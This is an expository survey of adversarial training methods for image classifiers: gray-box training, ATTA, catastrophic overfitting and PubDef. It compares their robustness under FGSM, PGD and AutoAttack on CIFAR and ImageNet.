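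For networks trained on FGSM examples, the curves have a deep valley on the left because the finished network is much less accurate on FGSM examples made on early checkpoints than on those made on late checkpoints, which are almost identical to it. This is a sign of gradient masking. Single-step training takes time to reach the degenerate minimum, so early checkpoints still have usable gradients, and some of the perturbations made with them also fool the finished network. Networks that are robust to strong attacks don't have this valley.

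Two later studies from the same laboratory show when the masking begins. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Venkatesh Babu, 2020) tracked the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on the same images without perturbation. In a LeNet-style network training on MNIST, this ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, FGSM made images easier to classify. As the ratio began to fall, the network's loss on a fixed set of FGSM examples from an ordinary network began to rise. With PGD training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

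The other study, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Venkatesh Babu, 2020), compared attacks at two points in the training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. FGSM raised the loss nearly as much as PGD did after 4,000 steps, but far less than PGD after 60,000.

To turn the plot into a single number, Vivek, Mopuri and Venkatesh Babu take the lowest point on the curve for a given budget. They call this the worst-case performance, $A_w$:

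$$A_w(\varepsilon) = \min_i \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_n + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i(x_n))\big) = y_n\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the finished network, $g_i$ is the input gradient of checkpoint $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the finished network classifies the perturbed image correctly. The FGSM-trained ResNet-18 had an $A_w$ of 56.1% at 8/255. The researchers recommended that others adopt the plot and $A_w$ as standard measures.

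### The training algorithm

Gray-box adversarial training adds perturbations from early checkpoints to the training data. For each batch of $m$ images, the program perturbs $k$ images with FGSM on the current network and another $p$ with FGSM on one saved checkpoint. It leaves the rest unchanged. The loss on the batch is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} L\big(\theta, x_j+\delta(\theta,x_j), y_j\big) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{k+p} L\big(\theta, x_j+\delta(\theta_s,x_j), y_j\big) + \sum_{j=k+p+1}^{m} L\big(\theta, x_j, y_j\big)\Big]$$

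where $\theta_s$ are the parameters of the saved checkpoint and $\delta$ is the FGSM perturbation. As in ensemble training, the network can't lower the middle sum by distorting its own gradients. The paper doesn't give $k$, $p$ or the training budget, so nobody could reproduce the method exactly from the text.

The program saves a checkpoint each time the training loss, averaged over the last ten steps, has fallen by 0.2 (the setting $D$) since the last save. It stops saving once the loss has fallen below 0.5 (the setting $EL$, for "end loss"). Vivek and colleagues reasoned that checkpoints far apart in loss should produce different perturbations, and that checkpoints from late in training would be redundant because the network changes so slowly by then.

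On CIFAR-10, a network that gives each of the ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so these settings produce about nine or ten checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the loss starts at about 4.6, so they produce about twenty checkpoints. Since the loss usually falls fastest at the start of training, most of these checkpoints should come from the early epochs, where the valley is.

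The program uses each checkpoint for a quarter of an epoch, a setting called $T$, because loading a new one at every step would be slow. After the last checkpoint, it returns to the first. With nine checkpoints, a full round takes two and a quarter epochs. Until the first checkpoint is saved, the program uses the network's random starting parameters instead.

Each perturbed image needs one gradient computation, as in ordinary single-step training, so a developer can use ten or twenty sources with little more computation than one requires. Vivek and colleagues contrast this with the ensembles of Tramèr and colleagues, which had at most four members.

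They also varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-10. Raising $D$ from 0.2 to 0.4, which roughly halves the number of checkpoints, made the valley deeper and wider. Raising $EL$ from 0.5 to 1.0, which leaves out the last few checkpoints, made it wider. Changing $T$ from a quarter to three quarters of an epoch made almost no difference.

At $D = 0.4$ the program still had about five fixed sources, yet the valley came back. Decoupling alone was therefore not enough, and the variety of sources seems to have mattered more here than Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet. Another possible explanation is that the test attacks come from checkpoints of the same training run, so saving more checkpoints for training also means training on more of the test attacks.

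### Results

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.2% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| FGSM on the current network | 87.1% | 79.3% | 56.1% | 22.9% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 82.6–83.3% | 72.4–73.8% | 54.0–56.1% | 31.0–34.8% |
| Gray-box | 89.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% | 60.8% |

| Training on CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
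| Ordinary | 20.8% | 11.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| FGSM on the current network | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 65.4–65.7% | 54.6–56.1% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Gray-box | 70.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

*Worst-case performance $A_w$ by budget, from Vivek and colleagues (2018). The three versions of ensemble training use different pre-trained networks.*

Gray-box training has the highest $A_w$ in every column, and its lead grows with the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it is 23 points ahead of both other methods. The comparison with ensemble training isn't quite fair on CIFAR-10, because the ensemble-trained networks were ResNet-34s and the others were ResNet-18s, but on CIFAR-100 all the methods used the same architecture.

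Ensemble training did no better than plain FGSM training on this test, except at the largest perturbation size on CIFAR-10. The ensemble-trained networks also had deep valleys, and early checkpoints of architectures not used in their training lowered their accuracy by 15 to 20% on CIFAR-100. Tramèr and colleagues had tested their networks only against fully trained held-out models, so partly trained ones may well have lowered accuracy more.

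Gray-box training also protected the network against checkpoints from other training runs. Vivek and colleagues attacked it with checkpoints from an ordinary training run and from an FGSM training run, and found no deep valleys in accuracy there either. However, these checkpoints had the same architecture as the target, and the attack was still FGSM.

### Why $A_w$ can be far too high

The name "worst-case performance" is too strong for $A_w$, which covers only one perturbation per checkpoint, about a hundred for each image. Strict robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if *no* perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it.

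It doesn't even combine those hundred, because it takes the minimum over checkpoints after averaging over images. If one checkpoint fools the network on 20% of images and another on a different 20%, $A_w$ is 80%, while an attacker who tries both brings accuracy down to 60%. In general,

$$\text{strict robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy against the best checkpoint for each image} \;\le\; A_w$$

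So a low $A_w$ proves that a network is fragile, but a network with a high $A_w$ may be fragile too. Accuracy under direct PGD can't fall below the strict robust accuracy, but it can be anywhere above it, including far below $A_w$. PGD builds its perturbations step by step against the finished network, and FGSM on a checkpoint may never produce similar ones. PGD-20 also needs less computation, at 20 gradients per image compared with 100 for a full robustness plot.

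On MNIST, gray-box training reached 96.6% at a budget of 0.3, compared with 89.0% for FGSM training and 61.0% to 88.7% for ensemble training. Vivek and colleagues also tested a budget of 0.5, where the gray-box network scored 63.2%, but $A_w$ is certainly too high in this case. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network can give that grey image only one label, and the most common digit in the MNIST test set, 1, makes up about 11% of the images. No classifier can therefore have a strict robust accuracy above about 11% at this budget, so $A_w$ overstates it by at least 50 points.

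This argument doesn't carry over to 8/255, where the images stay distinct. But another warning sign is that the gray-box network's $A_w$ on CIFAR-100 rises from 65.4% at 8/255 to 67.4% at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget. The attacks at 16/255 must have missed perturbations that work.

Vivek and colleagues themselves define *label leaking* as this pattern of higher accuracy under larger perturbations. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the direction of the perturbation carries information about that label. A network trained on many such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them, and larger perturbations make this easier. In the 2020 study of regularizers, an FGSM-trained WideResNet classified 98.5% of its own FGSM examples correctly, compared with 94.0% of unperturbed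 images.

Vivek and colleagues knew of the risk. Kurakin and two co-authors had recommended variants of FGSM that target the least likely class or a random one, which don't reveal the correct label. Vivek and colleagues compared these variants with FGSM and chose FGSM because it lowered accuracy more across a wide range of perturbation budgets, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

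Fixed checkpoints don't prevent label leaking. The network can't weaken the perturbations they produce, but it can still learn to recognize them, and gray-box training gives it many chances to do so by repeatedly using the same ten or twenty checkpoints. Label leaking may not explain the whole rise on CIFAR-100, because a single large step can also overshoot the harmful region. Either way, a single-step attack is a poor measure of this network's robustness.

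### What happened to similar networks under PGD

No one seems to have published a PGD result for gray-box training. The laboratory published at least three papers on single-step training in 2020, and two of them cite the method, but none includes it in its PGD tests. The trained networks are available for download from the laboratory's repository, val-iisc's *Gray-box Adversarial Training (GAT)*, so the test would take little work.

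The 2020 papers do show what PGD does to the two methods that gray-box training beat. These are results from Vivek and Venkatesh Babu for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Direct FGSM | MI-FGSM from an ordinary DenseNet | Direct PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| FGSM on the current network | 94.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
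| Ensemble (three versions) | 92.8–93.1% | 59.6–63.4% | 87.7–89.4% | 0.9–7.1% |
| PGD | 86.3% | 54.0% | 84.6% | 47.9% |

The ensemble-trained networks score slightly higher than the PGD-trained one under the transferred attack, mostly because their clean accuracy is higher. But under direct PGD they lose nearly all their accuracy, while the PGD-trained network keeps almost half. A developer who relied on transferred attacks would therefore choose a less robust network.

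Vivek, Revanur and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Plug-And-Pipeline* with ResNet-18, the architecture used in the 2018 CIFAR-10 tests. Their FGSM-trained network kept 98.3% accuracy under direct FGSM, 72.9% under MI-FGSM from an ordinary ResNet-18, and 0.0% under direct PGD-20. In 2018, a network with the same architecture and nearly the same training had an $A_w$ of 56.1%, so an $A_w$ well above 50% is compatible with no robustness to direct PGD-20.

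The results of gray-box training look more like those of a network that masks its gradients than those of a robust one. The PGD-trained networks in the 2020 papers kept only 54.0% and 55.6% accuracy under direct FGSM at 8/255. The gray-box ResNet-18 scored 79.3% against its most damaging checkpoint. Its last checkpoints are nearly identical to the finished network, so it presumably did at least that well under direct FGSM. A lead of more than 20 points over PGD training would be remarkable for a method that uses only single steps.

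Its accuracy on lightly perturbed images is also surprisingly high. At 2/255 the gray-box network had an $A_w$ of 89.5%, while the PGD-resistant networks in the three 2020 papers all scored below 88% even on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. Making those networks robust to PGD reduced their clean accuracy, but gray-box training appears not to have had this effect.

This evidence is circumstantial, and gray-box training may still produce more robust networks than FGSM or ensemble training because, unlike either, it uses perturbations from a point in training when FGSM was still nearly as strong as PGD on the network itself. A PGD accuracy of 10% or 20% would be consistent with everything in the 2018 paper. An accuracy near 79% would have been far above that of the PGD-trained networks of the time. In *Plug-And-Pipeline*, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept 48.9% accuracy under direct PGD-20 at 8/255.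 *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports about 52% under PGD-100 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a different method that is also abbreviated GAT.

The laboratory also criticized single-step training in two later papers. Vivek, Baburaj and Venkatesh Babu (2019), in *Regularizer to Mitigate Gradient Masking Effect During Single-Step Adversarial Training*, wrote that networks trained with single-step methods "are not robust". Vivek and Venkatesh Babu presented dropout scheduling as robust to multi-step attacks, "unlike" existing single-step methods. Gray-box training is a single-step method, though neither paper criticizes it specifically.

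### Repairing the gradients instead

By 2019 the laboratory had moved away from using perturbations from earlier checkpoints. Its later methods are designed to prevent gradient masking, so that single-step attacks on the current network remain useful throughout training.

One of them adds a penalty to the training loss, based on two adversarial versions of each image. One version comes from plain FGSM and the other from R+FGSM, which starts with a random step. The penalty is the squared distance between the network's logits on the two. This distance is small if the network's loss is smooth but larger if the network masks its gradients, so masking now raises the training loss. On CIFAR-10, WideResNets trained this way kept 49.1% accuracy under direct PGD-20, slightly more than the 47.9% from PGD training. Their clean accuracy was 83.5%.

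Dropout scheduling needs no penalty term. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and Vivek and Venkatesh Babu applied it after every nonlinear layer. On CIFAR-10, the dropout probability started at one half and fell to zero by the middle of training. The networks kept 45.7% accuracy under direct PGD with seven steps, compared with 47.2% for PGD training. An epoch took about 187 seconds, compared with 820 for PGD training and 159 for plain FGSM training.

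These experiments also suggest roughly how many strong perturbations a training batch needs when nothing else prevents masking. On MNIST, Vivek and Venkatesh Babu added I-FGSM examples to batches of FGSM examples, without any penalty. Accuracy under PGD improved substantially only when the number of added examples reached 40% of the batch size. If a similar threshold applies to examples from checkpoints, whether gray-box training works could depend on the value of $p$, which is unreported.

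*Plug-And-Pipeline* spreads the computation of iterative attacks over several training steps. It sets aside a tenth of a batch and, at each of the next few training steps, adds one small attack step to those images using the network's current parameters. Each perturbation therefore combines gradients from several slightly different versions of the network. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on these images and on FGSM versions of them. Making the perturbations takes 1.2 gradient computations per training image, compared with seven for PGD training. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 46.3% accuracy under direct PGD-20.

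When the researchers removed the penalty and trained on all the perturbed images, the network's accuracy was 97.8% under direct FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-20. Perturbations built up over successive versions of the network did not prevent gradient masking when they made up such a small share of the batch.

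## ATTA: perturbations carried from epoch to epoch

*Plug-And-Pipeline* builds up each perturbation over a few training steps and then discards it. ATTA, the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), stores one perturbation for every training image and improves it in each epoch. This makes PGD training about five times faster. Zheng and colleagues also reported that ATTA had higher robust accuracy than PGD training, but in a later test with stronger attacks, its accuracy was three to five points lower.

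### How well a perturbation survives an epoch

ATTA works only if perturbations from one epoch are still effective in the next. To check this, Zheng and colleagues trained a network with PGD-10 and saved checkpoints from the three epochs before the final one. They also trained three more networks in the same way from different random seeds. They computed perturbations on these six models and applied them to the final version of the first network.

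For each source, they divided the number of errors these perturbations caused on the final network by the number caused on the source, and did the same for the loss. Both ratios were above 0.93 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the sources were the three checkpoints, and lower when they were the networks trained from other seeds. (The paper defines both ratios as the inverse, but its results make sense only as defined here.) Perturbations transfer well between neighbouring checkpoints because a network's parameters change little in one epoch, so the checkpoints make nearly the same mistakes.

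### How strength accumulates

If a perturbation from an earlier checkpoint still works, new attack steps can build on it. Zheng and colleagues took one PGD step on an old checkpoint, continued from the perturbed image with one step on the next epoch's checkpoint, and repeated this up to the final network. On CIFAR-10, one step in each of ten epochs raised the final network's loss as much as 12 steps on that network alone. On MNIST, one step in each of 40 epochs matched 35 steps on the final network. Steps on earlier checkpoints were therefore about as effective as steps on the final network.

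ATTA does the same during training. With one attack step per epoch, the perturbed image in epoch $e$ is

$$x^{*}_{e} = \Pi\Big(x^{*}_{e-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_e, x^{*}_{e-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta_e$ are the current parameters and $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within the budget around the *original* image. The perturbation therefore gets better aimed over the epochs without growing past the budget.

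ATTA is only partly a transferred attack, because it starts from the old perturbation but computes the newest step on the current network. Gray-box training instead applies a saved checkpoint's perturbation unchanged. ATTA's newest step corrects pixels whose perturbations are out of date. On CIFAR-10, ATTA with one step per epoch moves each pixel by 0.015 within a budget of 0.031, so a pixel needs just over four epochs to get from one end of its range to the other. However, the newest step is still vulnerable to gradient masking, unlike perturbations from fixed sources. Attacks on language models have since used the same stepwise idea along fine-tuning checkpoints.

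### The algorithm

The training program keeps a perturbed copy of every image. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It applies the same random crop and flip to the original image and to the stored copy.
2. It takes $k$ attack steps on the current network, starting from the stored copy.
3. It takes an ordinary training step on the result.
4. It undoes the crop and flip, and stores the new perturbation for the next epoch.

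ATTA-1 takes one attack step per epoch and ATTA-10 takes ten.

Training programs for CIFAR-10 usually augment the data by adding a four-pixel border to each image, cutting out a random window of the original size, and flipping some of the results. This produces more varied training examples from a limited set of images, but a perturbation computed for one window would be applied to the wrong pixels in the next. ATTA therefore stores a perturbation for the whole bordered image. Each epoch updates the part inside that epoch's window, and ATTA undoes the crop and flip to keep the stored perturbation aligned with the image.

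When Zheng and colleagues reused perturbations without undoing the augmentation, ATTA-1's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. Clean accuracy rose from 85.71% to 91.65%, as expected if the misaligned perturbations were weak. Dropping augmentation also keeps the perturbations aligned, but it gave only 41.64% under PGD-20 and lowered clean accuracy to 82.53%.

The second problem is that parameters change quickly early in training, so the first perturbations soon become useless. On CIFAR-10, the program discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again from slight random noise. After each reset, ATTA-1 takes about two epochs to return to the edge of the budget. The program never resets on MNIST. The paper's ablations don't include the reset, so its contribution is unknown.

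### Results under PGD

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 21.63% | 435 min |
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 min |
| Free | 85.54% | 47.68% | 47.22% | 640 min |
| ATTA-1 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 min |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.60% | 690 min |

*WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, from Zheng and colleagues. "Free" training repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the parameter update.*

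ATTA-1 beat PGD-10 training by almost four points in a fifteenth of the time. Both figures somewhat overstate its advantage. PGD-1 takes as many attack steps per image as ATTA-1, yet it took three times as long. Most of that difference probably comes from the length of training, since ATTA ran for only 40 epochs and the other methods used their own developers' settings. Comparing ATTA-1 with ATTA-10 better shows how much time stored perturbations save. Going from ten steps to one cuts the time by a factor of five.

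ATTA-1's lead in accuracy also shrinks under a stronger attack. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered the ATTA-1 network's accuracy by 2.8 points and the PGD-10 network's by only 0.3, leaving a lead of 1.4 points. PGD-20 with 20 random starts lowered ATTA-1's accuracy to 48.48%.

On MNIST, ATTA-1 reached 96.31% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack after about five minutes of training. Training with PGD-40 took 65 minutes and reached 96.21%. Training with a single PGD step and no stored perturbations reached 15.82%.

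Zheng and colleagues also combined ATTA with TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The TRADES attack normally perturbs images to increase that difference. With ATTA, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.08% to 54.50% when the attack instead increased the loss on the correct label, probably because the label, unlike the network's outputs, stays the same from epoch to epoch.

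On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, ATTA-2 reached 43.51% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with a previously reported 43.40% for free training. ATTA-2's clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often fails suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and robust accuracy collapsed at epoch 20. Starting each FGSM step from random noise delayed the collapse to epoch 74. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden form of the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues described. PGD still fools the network after FGSM no longer does.

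In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the parameters every 100 batches to see what happens during the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two were no longer aligned. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so that attack did not reveal the collapse either.

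Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to the collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to reverse the collapse, which is expected if the network has reached the degenerate minimum.

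Two other studies describe the collapsed state. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that the loss peaks partway to the edge of the perturbation budget, at points FGSM does not test. The collapse starts with images that have large input gradients. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on collapsed networks contain class-specific patterns, much like backdoor triggers. The presence of class information in the perturbations resembles label leaking.

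### ATTA under AutoAttack

Huang and colleagues tested whether ATTA avoids the collapse using AutoAttack, now a standard test of robustness. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. One of them, Square, uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

| Budget | PGD-10 training | FGSM from random noise | ATTA-1 | ATAS |
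|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.27% | 0.00% | 46.84% | 48.72% |
| 12/255 | 36.95% | 0.00% | 29.85% | 33.58% |
| 16/255 | 27.24% | 0.00% | 19.11% | 22.58% |

*Accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, from Huang and colleagues. ATAS is their own variant of ATTA.*

ATTA kept much of its robustness at budgets where FGSM from random noise had none, but it was less robust than PGD training at every budget, by 4.4 points at 8/255. ATTA's original lead over PGD training was probably due largely to a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47.07% accuracy under PGD-20, while Huang and colleagues' slightly shallower one kept 53.53% under PGD-50, a stronger attack. ATTA was still faster to train, taking 1.70 hours compared with 8.49 for PGD training.

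With the smaller ResNet-18, FGSM from random noise didn't collapse at 8/255 and scored 42.95%, compared with 42.51% for ATTA, so stored perturbations brought no benefit there. ATTA looked better on ImageNet than in its original test. A ResNet-50 trained with it kept 45.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 40.80% for free training, which took about as long.

ATTA can collapse too. Huang and colleagues used a step of 4/255 for the results above, but accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero when they made the step much larger. Stored perturbations therefore seem to help mainly by making small steps sufficient. FGSM from random noise typically takes a step of 1.25 times the budget because it has to reach the edge of the budget in one step, while ATTA can reach it over several epochs. ATTA's smaller steps also mean that the network trains on some points inside the budget, where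 the loss of a collapsed network is highest. For example, with a budget of 8/255, a pixel raised by 8/255 whose gradient changes sign ends up raised by 4/255 rather than lowered by 8/255.

ATAS adjusts the step size for each image, taking smaller steps when that image's input gradient has been large. It made up between a third and a half of ATTA's deficit at these budgets without noticeably more computation.

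### Does the perturbation have to belong to the image?

Jia and colleagues tried three starting points for a single FGSM step. The first is the perturbation from the previous batch, which was made for other images. The second is the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as in ATTA. The third uses momentum to combine the image's gradients from all earlier epochs. They also added a penalty on the squared distance between the network's outputs at the starting point and after the step, much like the one Vivek and Venkatesh Babu used.

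| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 42.84% | 46.83% |
| Momentum over all epochs | 43.26% | 49.00% |

*Accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, from Jia and colleagues.*

Old perturbations prevented the collapse even without the penalty. But combining the penalty with random noise also prevented it, and gave higher accuracy than any of the old perturbations did without the penalty.

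Surprisingly, perturbations made for *other* images (second row) worked about as well as the image's own from the previous epoch. Accumulated strength, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, can't explain this, because a random other image's perturbation isn't aimed at the current image. Starting from something with the structure of an adversarial perturbation may be enough to prevent collapse. An image's own history clearly helped only when it went back over all epochs and the penalty was also used. That combination matched PGD training's score of 48.93% in 73 minutes instead of 265.

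### The price in memory

Keeping a perturbation for every ImageNet photograph requires storing more than 150 billion numbers. Huang and colleagues reduced storage 49-fold by shrinking each perturbation from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, then enlarging it again before use. Jia and colleagues used only the previous-batch version on ImageNet because it doesn't require storing a perturbation for every image. At 8/255, that version had 14.33% accuracy under PGD-50, while the accuracy of FGSM from random noise fell to zero.

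Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions. They didn't include ATTA, but they did include Jia and colleagues' method, under the name FGSM-PGI. It scored 49.89% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. PGD training with averaged parameters scored 50.49% but took 2.7 times as long. Two methods that store no perturbations did about as well as FGSM-PGI: NuAT scored 50.10% and LIET 49.99%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET scored 19.88% using 4.6 GB of graphics memory, while FGSM-PGI scored 19.55% using 18.6 GB. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes another method without stored perturbations, which changes the shape of the FGSM step. With a noisy start and a consistency term, it reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark. Storing perturbations is still a competitive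 way to train quickly, but it's hard to justify when memory is limited.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same idea outside image classification. Its interpretability method trains against a single set of adversarial variables that persists across batches, with three new attack steps on each batch. The evaluation uses fresh variables and more steps, because training might have left the persistent variables stuck at values that make a weak attack. For the same reason, ATTA's stored perturbations are useful for training but would be a poor test of the finished network.

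### Keeping old parameters instead

Storing old parameters takes far less space than storing a perturbation for every image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) combines stored perturbations with an ensemble of past parameters. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) uses averaged parameters, partly to avoid the memory that FGSM-PGI needs.

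*Learn from the Past* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier state of the network as a proxy to help defend the current network, which generates the perturbations. The proxy learns from the perturbed images first, and its response corrects the direction of the current network's parameter updates. The reasoning is almost the reverse of ATTA's. A perturbation fitted to the current parameters should do less harm to an earlier state, so the earlier state can still be useful. Liu and colleagues report improvements over PGD training of up to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 20.3% on CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack at 16/255.

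Pan's remedy for catastrophic overfitting also uses past parameters. During training, the program keeps a running average,

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{\theta} + 0.0005\,\theta$$

which mostly reflects the last 2,000 steps, or about five epochs. In Pan's experiments, this average stayed robust while the current parameters collapsed. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If it has dropped more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the current parameters with the average and carries on.

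Pan applied this to a single-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, level with PGD training with averaged parameters. Only one of the four needed any resets. In that run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch. The average had already begun to degrade by then, and the network finished at 7.94%. Resets also can't fix plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the parameters. Pan points out that with only four runs, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%.

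## PubDef: training only against attacks from public models

ATTA and its successors are meant to match the robustness of PGD training with less computation. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, deliberately gave up robustness to direct attacks. They trained classifiers only on clean images and images perturbed using a few publicly available models. On CIFAR-10, their network was 96.1% accurate on clean images and 88.6% accurate under the strongest of 264 transferred attacks, but direct PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%.

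### The attacker

The attacker in this work can download any public model trained for the same task and run any known attack on it. But the attacker doesn't have the target's parameters, can't train or fine-tune a surrogate, and can't send the target many queries. The defender knows the same public models.

The target's operator can impose most of these limits. Keeping the parameters secret prevents direct attacks. Query-based attacks build an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different images and using the target's answers, so an operator can hinder them by limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious series of queries, or returning only the predicted label. None of these measures stops an attacker who uses a downloaded model to perturb an image and submits the result once. Sitawarin and colleagues expect this attack to be the most common in practice because it requires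 the fewest resources.

The ban on training surrogates is harder to enforce. It excludes attacks such as the one Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that suitable training data may not be public, and that training may take more expertise and money than the attack is worth.

### From a game to a training loss

An attacker limited to a fixed list of public models and known attacks has a finite number of options, one for each pair of source model and attack. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the interaction between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy.

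In the simplest version, the defender trains one network against each option and picks one of these networks at random for each input. Suppose there are two sources, and each network scores 90% against its own source and 50% against the other. Choosing between the networks with equal probability gives 70%, whichever source the attacker uses. With four real sources and PGD as the only attack, the best random mixture of four such networks scored 73.0% on CIFAR-10.

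A single network trained against all four sources did much better, scoring between 90.4% and 96.3% depending on the source. This is the idea behind PubDef. Its loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_i(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta_i(x)$ is the perturbation from the $i$-th combination of source and attack, and the weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1. No $\delta_i$ depends on $\theta$. In ensemble adversarial training, some perturbations still come from the network in training, but here they all come from fixed sources.

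The simplest training method is to pick one combination at random at each step. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried using all the combinations at once, using only the most damaging ones, and giving more weight to those with the highest recent loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack varied by less than three points across these methods. On ImageNet, it ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%, and the headline result comes from the best method.

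Sitawarin and colleagues computed all the perturbations before training and made four versions of each from random starting points so that the network wouldn't overfit to one. They estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef training, including this preparation, take as much computation as 26 epochs of PGD training.

### A few models to represent many

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models with varied architectures. They found that a source's training procedure mattered more than its architecture, and sorted the CIFAR-10 models into four groups:

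- ordinary models
- models adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel
- models adversarially trained with a limit on the straight-line length of the whole perturbation
- models trained to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur

PubDef trains a network against attacks from one public model in each group, called a source model. The developer starts with an arbitrary ordinary model and the most robust model from each of the other groups. After training, the developer attacks the network from every public model and replaces a source model if another in its group produces a stronger attack. This led to no replacements for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For those last two datasets, PubDef uses only three source models because public models from the third group were hard to find.

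Leaving out a group shows how much the choice matters. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Groups used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No pixel-limited model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No length-limited model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| No corruption-trained model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

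In every case, the strongest attack came from the missing group. Adding a second model from another group to keep four sources narrowed the gap for the corruption-trained group but didn't change the overall pattern. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that fixed sources help mainly because they decouple the attack from the network being trained. Every version of PubDef is fully decoupled, yet accuracy varies by more than 30 points with the choice of sources, so variety clearly matters here. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later defence, trains a network to remove perturbations. It builds variety into the training schedule by favouring, after each batch, a source whose outputs differ from those of the last one.

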